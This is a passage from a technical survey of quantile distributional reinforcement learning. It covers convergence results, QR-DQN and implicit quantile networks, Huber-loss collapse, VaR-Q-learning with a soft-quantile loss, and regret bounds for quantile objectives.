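| $c/(t + t_0)$, with $c$ large enough | Order $T^{-1/2}$ |

The last schedule is the fastest but the hardest to use. The constant $c$ must grow in proportion to $m$, and it depends on how steep the targets' distribution functions are near the fixed point, which the agent doesn't know. With a well-chosen $c$, the error is of order $\sqrt{m/T}$, so doubling the number of estimates doubles the number of updates needed for the same accuracy.

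The proof has two stages because the expected update is almost linear in the error only near the fixed point. Farther away, the argument about the largest error shows that the estimates approach the fixed point, but it doesn't give a sharp rate. Near the fixed point, the expected update corrects estimates at extreme quantile levels only weakly, which could by itself slow learning in the tails, but the updates there are also less noisy. Accounting for both effects gives the sharp rate.

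These results assume that rewards have smooth, positive densities between 0 and 1, which makes the fixed point unique. They do not cover problems like the seller's, where the set of possible prices is finite.

An agent could also build a model from its samples and compute the fixed point from it. In the earlier paper by Cheng and colleagues, this approach has error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ for $n$ samples per state and action. The model-free method's error therefore depends on $m$ and the amount of data in the same way. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the dependence on $m$ comes from judging the estimates by their largest error. For measures that average the $p$-th power of the error, with $p$ greater than 2, the model-based approach also has a bound of order $n^{-1/p}$, which does not depend on $m$.

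*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves central limit theorems for the model-free algorithm, including when the data come from a single stream of experience, and uses these theorems to construct confidence intervals for the fixed-point quantiles. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence with probability 1 for a different objective, the quantiles of the long-run reward per step.

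### From QR-DQN to implicit quantile networks

Quantile temporal-difference learning began as part of a system for playing Atari games. An earlier distributional method, C51, fixed 51 possible returns in advance and learned their probabilities. Dabney and colleagues instead fixed the probabilities and learned the returns, so the designer no longer had to guess the range of returns. They also proved that the exact Bellman update followed by the quantile approximation is a contraction. Whether the sampled algorithm converges remained an open question until Rowland and colleagues analyzed it.

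Their agent, QR-DQN, modifies DQN, a neural network that learns to play games from the screen image. Where DQN outputs one value per action, QR-DQN outputs 200 quantile estimates per action. It still chooses the action with the highest mean, both when it acts and when it computes its targets. Across 57 games, its median score was 211% of a human player's, compared with 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN.

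Later in 2018, Dabney, Ostrovski, Silver and Munos introduced implicit quantile networks, which take the quantile level as an input. The network turns the level into a vector, multiplies that vector elementwise by its features of the state, and outputs the corresponding quantile for each action. Each training step draws random levels for both the estimates and the targets, then compares every estimate with every target using the quantile loss. One network thus represents the whole quantile function, with no fixed number of levels. Jullien, Deffayet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Dual Expectile-Quantile Regression*, credit this change with improving performance.

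In 2019, fully parameterised quantile functions added a second network that learns which quantile levels to use. Separately trained outputs may put the 25% quantile above the 75% quantile, so other researchers have designed networks whose quantiles can't cross. Researchers have also used quantile methods outside games, for example to steer stratospheric balloons, control robot arms and search for faster matrix multiplication algorithms.

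### Quantiles as a way to estimate the mean

Most of these agents use their quantiles only to compute a mean, which they could instead learn directly. One explanation for why they learn quantiles is that predicting a whole distribution helps to train a neural network. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, found that learning quantiles has a benefit even without a network.

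On nine small problems, they compared ordinary temporal-difference learning, which estimates only the mean, with the average of 128 quantile estimates. The problems combined three kinds of transitions, from deterministic to highly random, with deterministic, Gaussian or exponentially distributed rewards. They ran each method for 1,000 updates at a range of step sizes and repeated every run 1,000 times. The quantile method had a lower squared error on every problem with random transitions, even those with deterministic rewards. Its advantage was large for rewards with infinite variance. It was also less sensitive to overly large step sizes.

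Ordinary learning was far better in the fully deterministic problem. Quantile updates have bounded steps, which help when large errors are mostly noise but slow learning when those errors carry information. If the correct value is 100 and the target is always 100, an ordinary update with step size 1 is exact after one transition. A median estimate that starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1 rises by only 0.05 per update, so it needs 2,000 updates to reach 100.

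The number of quantile estimates matters too, because the average of a few quantiles can be far from the mean. Estimating only the median did worse than ordinary learning in several problems, while using 16 estimates did about as well as using 128.

Bounded steps are only part of the explanation. The researchers also tried a variant that formed its target from the next state's mean and learned only the distribution of this one-step target. Its steps were also bounded, but it was generally less accurate than the full method, and worse than ordinary learning in several random problems. Near the fixed point, the variance of its updates was often several times as high as the full method's. A single target always moves an estimate by the full $\beta\alpha_i$ or $\beta(1-\alpha_i)$, whereas with $m$ targets, some usually fall on each side of the estimate and their effects partly cancel.

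### How the Huber loss can collapse the distribution

Many deep learning agents do not use the plain quantile loss. Dabney and colleagues suspected that its corner at zero might hamper neural networks, and also tested a version based on the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$\ell^{\kappa}_\alpha(\delta) = \big|\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{\delta < 0\}\big| \times \begin{cases} \delta^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa, \\ |\delta| - \kappa/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

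Their best Atari results used this loss with $\kappa = 1$. The median score with the plain quantile loss was 199%.

The minimiser of the new loss is generally not a quantile. When all errors are smaller than $\kappa$, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, and its minimiser is an expectile, which depends on the sizes of errors as well as their signs. Suppose the return is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its 25% and 75% quantiles are −0.5 and 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the minimiser $y$ at level 0.75 satisfies $0.75(0.5 - y) = 0.25(y + 0.5)$, which gives $y = 0.25$. By symmetry, the minimiser at level 0.25 is −0.25.

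Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If there is no reward between states and $\gamma = 1$, the targets for the preceding state are −0.25 and 0.25, and its learned estimates are −0.125 and 0.125. Each step further back halves the spread again, although the true distribution is the same in every state. After a few steps, the estimates are almost equal to the mean.

How much this shrinkage matters depends on the scale of the returns. If they were −50 and 50, the same calculation would give estimates of about −49.67 and 49.67, and each step back would move both toward the mean by only 1/3 of a unit. A $\kappa$ that is harmless in one problem can therefore collapse the estimates to the mean in another.

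Jullien and colleagues measured the effect in implicit quantile networks after 200 million frames of training on five Atari games, which they made random by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. The distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles, divided by the scale of the values, was 1.25 with the plain quantile loss and 0.144 with the Huber loss. This collapse does little harm to an agent that acts on the mean, so game scores don't reveal it. But an agent that acted on the 10% quantile would be nearly risk-neutral when it was meant to be risk-averse.

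One paper uses two networks to keep the efficiency of a squared loss without collapsing the spread of the return distribution. The main network learns expectiles. A second, small network learns which expectile has the same value as each quantile, and trains on the plain quantile loss. The targets use only the resulting quantiles, which are valid samples of the return, so the distribution keeps its spread under bootstrapping. An earlier method recovered samples from expectiles by solving an equation at each update, and ran about 25 times slower in the paper's setup.

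The new agent matched the Huber version's score and beat the plain quantile version's. Its relative spread was 0.721. Nobody knows the true return distributions in these games, so a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. In one game, Battlezone, the researchers compared the predicted variance with the variance of the returns the agent received, and the new agent's prediction came closer than the Huber version's as training progressed. The small network is the same for all states and actions, which is strictly valid only if their return distributions have the same shape apart from location and scale. That assumption can fail when one action leads to drastically different outcomes.

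## Learning a policy that maximises a quantile

Quantile temporal-difference learning estimates the return of a fixed policy. To learn a policy that maximises a static quantile, an agent must also compare actions, and the better action can depend on how much reward it has already collected. One approach is to search for the highest target return the agent can reach often enough, and another is to learn a separate value for every risk level.

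### Searching for the target

Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route. In their setting, every episode ends in one of finitely many end states, ranked from the worst, $g_1$, to the best, $g_n$. The method needs only this ranking, so it also works when a person can rank the endings but can't put numbers on them. A problem with ordinary rewards fits this form if the state also records the reward collected so far, although this can add many states.

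Suppose the agent already knew that the end state $g_k$ was the best upper $\alpha$-quantile any policy can reach. It could then give itself a reward of 1 for ending in $g_k$ or better and 0 otherwise. The mean of this reward is the probability of reaching the target, which ordinary Q-learning can maximise. In the earlier coin-flip example, the agent wins 0 or 10 and then chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 14 or 0. With a target of 14, it takes the sure 4 after winning 10 and gambles after winning 0. It reaches the target with probability 0.75, more than the 0.7 that a 30% quantile requires. No policy reaches the next possible total, 24, with probability above 0.25, so 14 is the best 30% quantile.

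The agent doesn't know $k$, so it keeps a guess $\theta$ and adjusts it. If the best probability of reaching the target is below $1-\alpha$, the target is too ambitious and $\theta$ falls by $1/n$ at step $n$. Otherwise $\theta$ rises by $1/n$. Because $\theta$ is usually not a whole number, Gilbert and Weng smooth the reward for ending in $g_i$:

$$R_\theta(g_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta \le i, \\ i + 1 - \theta & \text{if } i < \theta < i+1, \\ 0 & \text{if } \theta \ge i+1. \end{cases}$$

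A fractional $\theta$ causes no problem. If $\theta$ lies between $k$ and $k+1$, endings worse than $g_k$ have a reward of 0 and no ending has a reward above 1. A policy with a mean reward of at least $1-\alpha$ must therefore reach $g_k$ or better with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Solving the whole problem again after every change in $\theta$ would take too long, so the two searches run at the same time but at different speeds. The step size for $\theta$ shrinks faster than the one for Q-learning, and the ratio of the first to the second goes to zero. $\theta$ therefore changes so slowly that the Q-learning target is almost fixed, and each update to $\theta$ uses action values that have almost converged for the current $\theta$. This is called two-timescale stochastic approximation.

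Gilbert and Weng tested the method on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. A contestant faces up to 15 questions of increasing difficulty, may use each of three lifelines once, and can walk away with the money at any point. A contestant who answers wrongly loses everything except an amount guaranteed after questions 5 and 10. The agent maximised the upper 30% quantile in one run of 1 million steps and one of 10 million. The estimated probability of reaching the target approached 0.7 with shrinking oscillations, and $\theta$ approached 4. The agent's actual success rate stayed a little lower because the agent took random actions 1% of the time to explore.

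The experiment is encouraging, but the paper has no convergence proof, and the steps of $1/n$ are restrictive. Over 10 million updates they add up to about 16.7, so $\theta$ can't move further than that. This is enough for a quiz with 15 questions, but a problem with 1,000 possible endings would need larger steps. The agent also learns the answer for only one risk level and one starting state, so a different level needs a new search. At the end of the paper, Gilbert and Weng suggest a different kind of algorithm, based on the fact that a quantile minimises a piecewise linear function.

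### One transition, one update

Hau and colleagues built such an algorithm, VaR-Q-learning, and published it in 2025. It starts from the recursion in which the value at level $\alpha$ is the VaR of a target that uses a random next level $u$. Since VaR is one of the minimisers of the expected quantile loss, the learner looks for

$$q(s,\alpha,a) \in \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\alpha\big(r(s,a,S') + \gamma \max_{a'} q(S',u,a') - y\big)\Big].$$

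The expectation covers everything random about the transition, so one sample is enough for a step downhill. With the plain quantile loss, an update has four stages:

1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r$ and reaches $s'$.
2. It draws a next level $u$ at random.
3. It looks up the best action in $s'$ at that level and forms the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u,a')$.
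4. It moves $q(s,\alpha,a)$ up by $\beta\alpha$ if the target is at or above the estimate, and down by $\beta(1-\alpha)$ if the target is below it.

In the earlier example, an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise, and B pays 4 with probability 0.6 and 12 otherwise. Suppose the estimate at level 0.25 is 6 and $\beta = 0.1$. If the agent reaches B and draws $u = 0.5$, the target is 4 and the estimate falls to 5.925. If it draws $u = 0.75$, the target is 12 and the estimate rises to 6.025. Across A and B, the target is below 6 with probability 0.4, so the estimate falls by an average of 0.015 per update, towards the correct value of 4.

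Delage presents the version with one random next level per update. An agent could instead average over all the levels in its table, as quantile temporal-difference learning does, which would reduce the noise but require more lookups. Either way, the reward and the next state do not depend on $\alpha$, so a single transition can update the estimates for every level at once. The agent can also follow any policy while it learns, however cautious or bold, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

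The table holds the best quantile at every level, so the user can choose $\alpha$ after training. Unlike the two-timescale method, this method does not search for a target or record the accumulated reward.

### Rounding the risk level

Hau and colleagues' table holds values only at the $J$ levels $0, 1/J, \dots, (J-1)/J$, so the agent has to round a random level $u$ to this grid. The best quantile never decreases as the level rises, so rounding down can only lower the target. Rounding down at every step of the recursion therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, and rounding up at every step gives an upper bound.

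With $J = 4$ in the example with A and B, rounding down gives A the values 0, 10, 10 and 10, each with probability 1/4, and gives B the values 4, 4, 4 and 12. Rounding up gives 10, 10, 10, 10 and 4, 4, 12, 12. (VaR at level 1 is infinite, so the highest possible return from each state takes its place here.) The bounds on the value before the transition are:

| Level | Rounding down | True VaR | Rounding up |
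|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

With 20 levels, the two bounds agree at every grid level except 0.35. A user can therefore compare the bounds to check whether the grid is fine enough, without knowing the true value.

The lower bound is also useful because an agent can always achieve it. After each transition, the agent moves to the smallest grid level at which the value in the rounded-down table is still at least the agent's target. The average of these levels is at most $\alpha$, for the same reason as without rounding, so the agent misses the target with probability at most $\alpha$.

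The grid must be finer when the agent makes more decisions, because rounding errors can add up. Each rounding changes a level by less than $1/J$, and an agent with $T$ decisions rounds at most $T-1$ times. The lower bound at level $\alpha$ is therefore at least the true value at level $\alpha - (T-1)/J$, and the upper bound is at most the true value at level $\alpha + (T-1)/J$. With 100 decisions and $J = 4096$, the shift is at most 2.4 percentage points, so the lower bound for the 25% quantile is no worse than the true 22.6% quantile. With $J = 256$, the shift could be as large as 39 points, which is more than 25, so the lower bound for the 25% quantile has no such guarantee. These shifts are worst cases, and with discounting, rounding errors in late decisions affect only a small part of the return.

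### Flat stretches at every grid level

The grid makes non-unique quantiles much more common. In a generic problem they arise by coincidence, but a deterministic transition on this grid gives $J$ equally likely targets, as in the earlier example with the targets 2, 3, 7 and 9. The quantile is then ambiguous at every interior grid level $j/J$ where neighbouring targets differ.

Random transitions make ties less common but still possible. If $j$ of the $J$ values for each possible next state lie below a gap, the probability below the gap is $j/J$ regardless of the transition probabilities.

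While one estimate drifts along a flat stretch, the targets of other estimates that bootstrap from it move too.

The Huber version of the loss from the previous section might seem to be a remedy, since it rounds off the corner. Hau and colleagues give a counterexample. Let the outcome be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let $\alpha = \kappa = 0.5$. For an estimate $y$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, both errors are at least 0.5 in size, so both fall on the linear part of the loss. The expected loss is

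$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times \big[(1 - y - 0.25) + (1 + y - 0.25)\big] = 0.375,$$

which does not depend on $y$. Every point from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ is optimal. The Huber loss has curvature only within $\kappa$ of an outcome, and a wide gap has no outcomes in the middle.

### The soft-quantile loss

To get a unique minimum, the loss needs some curvature everywhere. Hau and colleagues' soft-quantile loss provides it by adding a shallow quadratic to the linear parts. Let $w = \alpha$ for errors $\delta \ge 0$ and $w = 1 - \alpha$ for negative errors. For $0 < \kappa \le 1$,

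$$\ell^\kappa_\alpha(\delta) = w \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{\delta^2}{2\kappa} & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa, \\[2mm] \dfrac{\kappa\delta^2}{2} + (1-\kappa^2)\Big(|\delta| - \dfrac{\kappa}{2}\Big) & \text{if } |\delta| > \kappa. \end{cases}$$

Its derivative is continuous and always increasing:

$$\partial\ell^\kappa_\alpha(\delta) = w \times \begin{cases} \delta/\kappa & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa, \\ \kappa\delta + (1-\kappa^2)\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta) & \text{if } |\delta| > \kappa. \end{cases}$$

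The learner adds $\beta\,\partial\ell^\kappa_\alpha(y - q)$ to its estimate $q$, where $y$ is the target. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, this becomes the plain quantile update.

The slope of the derivative is $w/\kappa$ near zero and $w\kappa$ further out, so it always lies between two constants:

$$\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)}{\kappa}.$$

The lower constant makes the loss strongly convex, so the loss has a single minimiser and the average update moves the estimate toward it by an amount at least proportional to the distance between them. The upper constant limits how much the update can change when the estimate or the target changes slightly. In the Huber counterexample, the soft-quantile loss has its only minimum at 0.

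A unique minimum may not be the VaR, though. With the targets 2, 3, 7 and 9, the VaR at level 1/2 is 7, the upper end of the flat stretch, but the soft-quantile loss picks 5.25, the mean of the four targets, for every permitted $\kappa$. The error is usually small because the estimate stays between two neighbouring values in the table, which are usually close when there are hundreds of levels.

There is also a bias when the quantile is unique, and it depends on the units of reward. In the earlier three-point example, the outcome is 0, 4 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the 25% quantile is 4. Rescaling the outcomes with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.1 gives:

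| Outcomes | 25% quantile | Soft-quantile minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.004, 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0043 |
| 0, 4, 10 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 0, 4,000, 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,295 |

The minimiser of the soft-quantile loss is an expectile when all errors are smaller than $\kappa$. It is also nearly an expectile when typical errors are much larger than $1/\kappa$, because the shallow quadratic then outweighs the linear part. The Huber loss has only the first problem. A user of the soft-quantile loss should therefore rescale rewards so that the important differences between returns are well above $\kappa$ and their full range is well below $1/\kappa$.

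A small $\kappa$ reduces the bias but slows learning. In the example with targets 2, 3, 7 and 9, suppose $\kappa = 0.01$ and the estimate at level 1/2 is 6.25, which is 1 too high. Each update moves the estimate up or down by about $0.5\beta$, but the average movement towards 5.25 is only $0.005\beta$, so the random part of each step is about a hundred times as large as the average progress.

Near an outcome, the steps can instead be too large. With the same $\kappa$ and a single certain target, the estimate at level 1/2 settles on the target only if $\beta$ is below 0.04. Above that, each step taken close to the target overshoots it by more than the original error. The ratio of the two constants measures this conflict between steps that are too small in the gaps and too large near the outcomes. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the ratio is 190,000.

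### What the convergence theorem covers

Hau and colleagues prove that VaR-Q-learning converges with probability 1. The setting is a finite MDP with a finite horizon, and the table has a separate entry for each stage, state, risk level and action. Delage states the conditions for levels strictly between 0 and 1. Level 0 is a special case, since the lower constant is zero there and nothing in the loss discourages an estimate that is far too low. The other conditions concern the updates:

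- Next states come from the true transition probabilities, and next levels are uniform on the grid.
- The step sizes used for each entry of the table add up to infinity.
- The squares of those step sizes have a finite sum.
- The width $\kappa$ is positive.

The first condition on the step sizes implies that the agent updates every entry infinitely often.

We can see why the estimates converge by working backwards from the last decision. There, the target is just the reward, whose distribution never changes, so the update is stochastic gradient descent on a fixed, strongly convex loss, and the standard theory applies. At the decision before that, the targets move while the last-stage estimates are still settling. But if those estimates are all within $\varepsilon$ of their limits, each target is within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of its final value. Raising every outcome by $\gamma\varepsilon$ raises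 the soft-quantile minimiser by exactly $\gamma\varepsilon$, and raising outcomes by less can't raise it by more. The minimiser that the second-to-last estimates move towards is therefore within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of its final value, and it converges to that value as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The same reasoning applies at each earlier decision, back to the first.

This argument relies on strong convexity at each stage. Without it, the estimates could keep moving along a flat part of the loss, and earlier stages would have no fixed target to converge to.

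The limit solves the recursion with VaR replaced by the soft-quantile minimiser and the whole interval replaced by the grid. It approximates the optimal values but does not generally equal them. The theorem gives no rate.

Since $\kappa$ must be positive, the theorem does not cover the plain quantile loss. Hau and colleagues suggest that the differential inclusions Rowland and colleagues used for fixed policies could handle that case. That result would presumably guarantee convergence to a set of solutions, not to a single point in it.

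### One action per level or one action for all

Like implicit quantile networks, VaR-Q-learning learns values for many quantile levels, draws a random level for the target and fits its estimates with some form of quantile loss. As Hau and colleagues discuss, the two methods differ in how they choose the next action. An implicit quantile network chooses one action in the next state by averaging each action's quantile estimates, with equal weights or with weights that favour certain levels, and uses that action's quantiles at every level. VaR-Q-learning chooses the best action separately for each level.

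In the coin-flip example, an agent that picks the action in C with the highest mean always gambles, and the 30% quantile of its total is 10. An agent that picks the action in C with the highest 30% quantile always takes the sure 4, and the 30% quantile of its total is 4. VaR-Q-learning can reach 14 because its best action in C depends on the level, which it updates after the coin flip. An agent that must use one action in C for all levels can't reach 14, however accurately it learns the quantiles.

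Choosing one action has the advantage that the learned quantiles describe the return of a single policy. A user can average them to get that policy's mean or plot them as a distribution. This doesn't work for the values in VaR-Q-learning, because values at different levels can belong to different policies. In C, they average 9, but no policy has a mean above 7.

### Tests on seven small problems

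Hau and colleagues tested their approach on seven tabular problems with a horizon of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. Their main comparison tests the recursion rather than learning from samples. They gave the planner the transition probabilities, solved the recursion with $J = 4096$ levels, and compared the resulting policy with those of other risk-sensitive methods. They estimated the 25% quantile of each policy's return from 10,000 episodes, so the fraction of returns below the true quantile has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points.

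The largest gap relevant to choosing between the static quantile and nested VaR comes from a cliff-walking problem, where the static method achieved a 25% quantile of −9.11 and the policy that maximised nested VaR achieved −86.10. One possible reason is that a nested 25% quantile can be unaffected by accidents with a probability below 25% at each step, even if an accident somewhere along the way is very likely. An agent would score −9.11 by taking a penalty of 1 on each of 23 steps and then reaching a goal with no further penalty. Delage's talk shows a grid with penalties of this kind, including 50 for damage.

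On riverswim, a standard problem about swimming against a current, most of the methods tied at 50.0 for the 25% quantile. Their policies may still differ, but a user who cares only about that quantile gains nothing from the more complicated objective here. The benefit depends on the problem, so the cliff-walking result may not be typical.

Hau and colleagues ran Q-learning with $J = 256$, and the learned values converged to those from planning. The values also converged with $\kappa = 0$, a case the theorem excludes.

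The theorem does not cover these runs even when $\kappa$ is positive, for two reasons. First, the learner dropped the stage from its table and used one set of values for all 100 decisions. This reduces the storage per state and action from 25,600 numbers to 256, and it should change the values very little because a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.00003. Second, the step sizes shrank geometrically, so their sum is finite.

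The second feature affects what we can conclude from the result for $\kappa = 0$. A plain quantile update never moves an estimate by more than the step size. If the step sizes have a finite sum, every estimate must converge, whether or not it has found a quantile, so convergence is not evidence that the algorithm works. The estimates' closeness to the planned values does support the algorithm, although with 256 levels even an estimate that stops at a random point on a flat stretch may be close to the right answer.

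### Larger problems and longer horizons

A table with an entry for every state is possible only in small problems. Delage ends the 2025 talk by naming deep reinforcement learning based on these results as a prospect for large problems. A natural design would use an implicit quantile network, which already takes the quantile level as an input, and choose the next action separately for each sampled level. The convergence theorem would not cover this design, because changing the network's weights to correct one estimate also changes the others.

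The argument about targets suggests that a proof is possible for an infinite horizon with discounting. Replacing VaR by the soft-quantile minimiser never increases the largest difference between two sets of targets, so each round of the exact recursion multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The talk gives an infinite-horizon theorem for this kind of Q-learning, but for a nested measure built from expectiles. Delage also describes Q-learning for the long-run average risk per step in undiscounted infinite-horizon problems, again with nested measures. One version follows the gradient of a loss and converges in experiments, though without a proof. The version with a proof needs a simulator that can produce several next states from the same state and action.

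*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a finite horizon and static quantiles, but returns to learning a model. Its algorithm, UCB-QRL, estimates the transition probabilities in every episode, works out which other probabilities are consistent with the data, and plans for the most favourable of these. This optimism directs the agent towards actions it has rarely tried, whereas the theorem for VaR-Q-learning assumes that the agent tries everything often enough.

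## How much data and computation a quantile objective needs

The convergence theorem for VaR-Q-learning doesn't establish how many episodes the agent needs. In their paper on smoothed quantile objectives, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues address this for an agent that learns a model of its environment. They bound the agent's regret, which is the total amount it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start.

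In their notation, $\tau$ replaces $\alpha$ as the quantile level, $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode, and $T$ is the number of episodes. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and every episode starts in the same state. If the agent follows policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$, its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\tau(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( \max_\pi q^-_\tau(G^\pi) - q^-_\tau(G^{\pi_t}) \Big),$$

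where $G^\pi$ is the return under policy $\pi$ and $q^-_\tau$ is the lower quantile. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

### The lower-buffered quantile

Suppose a policy's return is 0 with probability $p$ and 10 otherwise. Its quantile at $\tau = 0.25$ is 10 if $p = 0.24$ and 0 if $p = 0.26$, so a small error in the probability can cause a large error in the quantile.

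The lower-buffered quantile averages the quantiles at levels just below $\tau$:

$$Q^\beta_\tau(X) = \frac1\beta \int_{\tau-\beta}^{\tau} q^-_u(X)\,du, \qquad 0 < \beta \le \tau.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the buffered quantile in the example falls steadily from 10 to 0 as $p$ rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so an error of 0.01 in $p$ now changes it by at most 1. In general, the buffered quantiles of two distributions differ by at most $1/\beta$ times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, because the gap between their quantile functions inside the buffer is only part of the total gap.

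A wider buffer is more stable but further from the original objective. At $\beta = \tau$, the buffered quantile is the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes, which is CVaR.

### The threshold $\rho_\tau$

If $p = 0.24$ in the example, the quantile is 10 at every level above 0.24. A buffer of 0.01 or less therefore gives exactly 10, with no smoothing bias. The largest harmless buffer is the distance from $\tau$ down to the probability of falling strictly below the quantile. The smallest such distance over all deterministic policies is

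$$\rho_\tau = \min_\pi \Big\{ \tau - P\big(G^\pi < q^-_\tau(G^\pi)\big) \Big\}.$$

In a finite problem with deterministic rewards, $\rho_\tau$ is always positive. Any buffer up to $\rho_\tau$ leaves every policy's quantile unchanged.

The quantile function has a plateau here because of an atom, a single return with positive probability. A flat stretch of the distribution function instead makes the quantile ambiguous. Both can occur together. If $p$ is exactly 0.25, every number from 0 to 10 is a 25% quantile. The lower quantile is 0 and no return is below it, so the distance is 0.25, the largest possible value. But any decrease in $p$, however small, would raise the lower quantile to 10, because a large $\rho_\tau$ protects only against probability moving below the quantile.

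### An optimistic algorithm and its regret

The algorithm, UCB-BQRL, builds on UCB-QRL. In each episode, the agent again plans for the most favourable model that is consistent with its data, but it now maximises the buffered quantile, and the buffer shrinks from one episode to the next. The buffer in episode $t$ is $\beta_t = \tau/\log(e+t)$. It starts at $\tau$, so the agent begins by maximising CVaR and gradually moves towards the quantile. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

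$$e^{\tau/\rho_\tau} + H^2\sqrt{SAT},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The exponential term is the regret from planning with the wrong objective until the buffer shrinks to $\rho_\tau$, which takes about $e^{\tau/\rho_\tau}$ episodes. For $\tau = 0.25$ and $\rho_\tau = 0.01$, this is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion episodes, which would take more than two years at a thousand episodes per second. The full theorem multiplies the number of episodes by $2H$. Regret can never exceed $HT$, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ passes 144 billion.

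The other term comes from errors in the estimated model. An error at one decision affects only the rewards after it, and summing these effects over an episode gives the factor $H^2$. Optimistic algorithms that maximise the mean have regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ or better. This comparison makes the quantile bound look slightly better than it is, because the bound omits a factor of $\log(T)/\tau$ and treats as constant a quantity that grows like $\sqrt S$.

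The exponential term comes from the slow buffer schedule and can be avoided, because the theorem allows any schedule that never increases. If the user knows that $\rho_\tau$ is at least 0.01, a fixed buffer of 0.01 removes the exponential term and replaces $\log(T)/\tau$ with 100, a value that $\log(T)/\tau$ itself reaches after 72 billion episodes. A user who knows nothing about $\rho_\tau$ could choose $\beta_t = \tau(1+t)^{-1/4}$, which falls to 0.01 after about 390,000 episodes. The estimation term then grows like $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

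More seriously, $\rho_\tau$ is a minimum over all policies, including absurd ones. Consider a seller whose first offer is always 5 and who can then see nine random offers. A policy can wait for the last offer and accept or refuse it depending on the whole sequence. Since there are $25^9$ equally likely sequences, choosing which ones to refuse can bring the probability of ending with nothing to within $25^{-9}$ of almost any level. So $\rho_\tau$ is below one in a trillion, and the bound is useless for this seller with either schedule.

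The regret bound that Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proved earlier for UCB-QRL has the factor $(2/\kappa)^H$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest probability jump at any quantile the recursion uses. For the seller, $\kappa$ is at most 0.04, so this factor is at least $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$. The newer bound lacks this factor but is far larger still for this seller, because $\rho_\tau$ shrinks exponentially as the number of offers grows. Regret bounds for model-free methods such as VaR-Q-learning were an open problem when the UCB-QRL paper appeared.

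### A lower bound for every algorithm

The newer paper also states a lower bound. For every learning algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order

$$\frac{H}{\rho_\tau}\sqrt{AT}.$$

The proof uses a problem with two states. The agent's first action either succeeds and earns a reward of 1 at each of the remaining $H-1$ decisions, or fails and earns nothing. One special action fails with probability $\tau - \rho$, and all the others fail with probability $\tau + \rho$. With $\tau = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.01$, these probabilities are 24% and 26%, so the 25% quantile of the total reward is $H-1$ for the special action and 0 for the others.

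A wrong choice reduces the objective by 2% of $H-1$ for an agent that maximises the mean and by all of $H-1$ for the quantile agent, which is 50 times as much, or $1/(2\rho)$ times in general. Finding the special action is a bandit problem, meaning a repeated choice among actions with unknown success rates. In the hardest bandit problems, regret for the mean grows like $\sqrt{AT}$, and multiplying this by $1/\rho$ gives the stated bound.

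This last step works only for a limited range of $T$. The hardest bandit problem for $T$ episodes has a gap of order $\sqrt{A/T}$ between the actions, but here the gap is fixed at $2\rho$. The two gaps match when $T$ is of order $A/\rho^2$. The bound is then of order $HT$, so the agent does little better than guessing. With many more episodes, an agent can identify the special action after roughly $(A/\rho^2)\log T$ trials, and its regret on these problems grows only like $\log T$. The proof therefore doesn't support the theorem's claim of $\sqrt T$ growth for every larger $T$. It still shows that an agent may need on the order of $A/\rho^2$ episodes to find the best quantile. For $\rho = 0.01$, that is 10,000 episodes per action, ignoring constants.

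### Sample bounds for chance constraints

The factor $1/\rho^2$ also appears in a related problem. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study an agent that maximises its mean return while keeping its total discounted cost under a limit with a required probability. This is a constraint on a quantile of the cost. They compare the agent with the best policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin $\rho$ to spare. To satisfy the constraint and come within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's mean return, the agent needs a number of samples per state and action of order

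$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound. The $\varepsilon$ term is the usual cost of estimating a mean return. The $\rho$ term is the cost of checking the probability. Nothing here is exponential, and because the user chooses $\rho$, absurd policies can't make it tiny.

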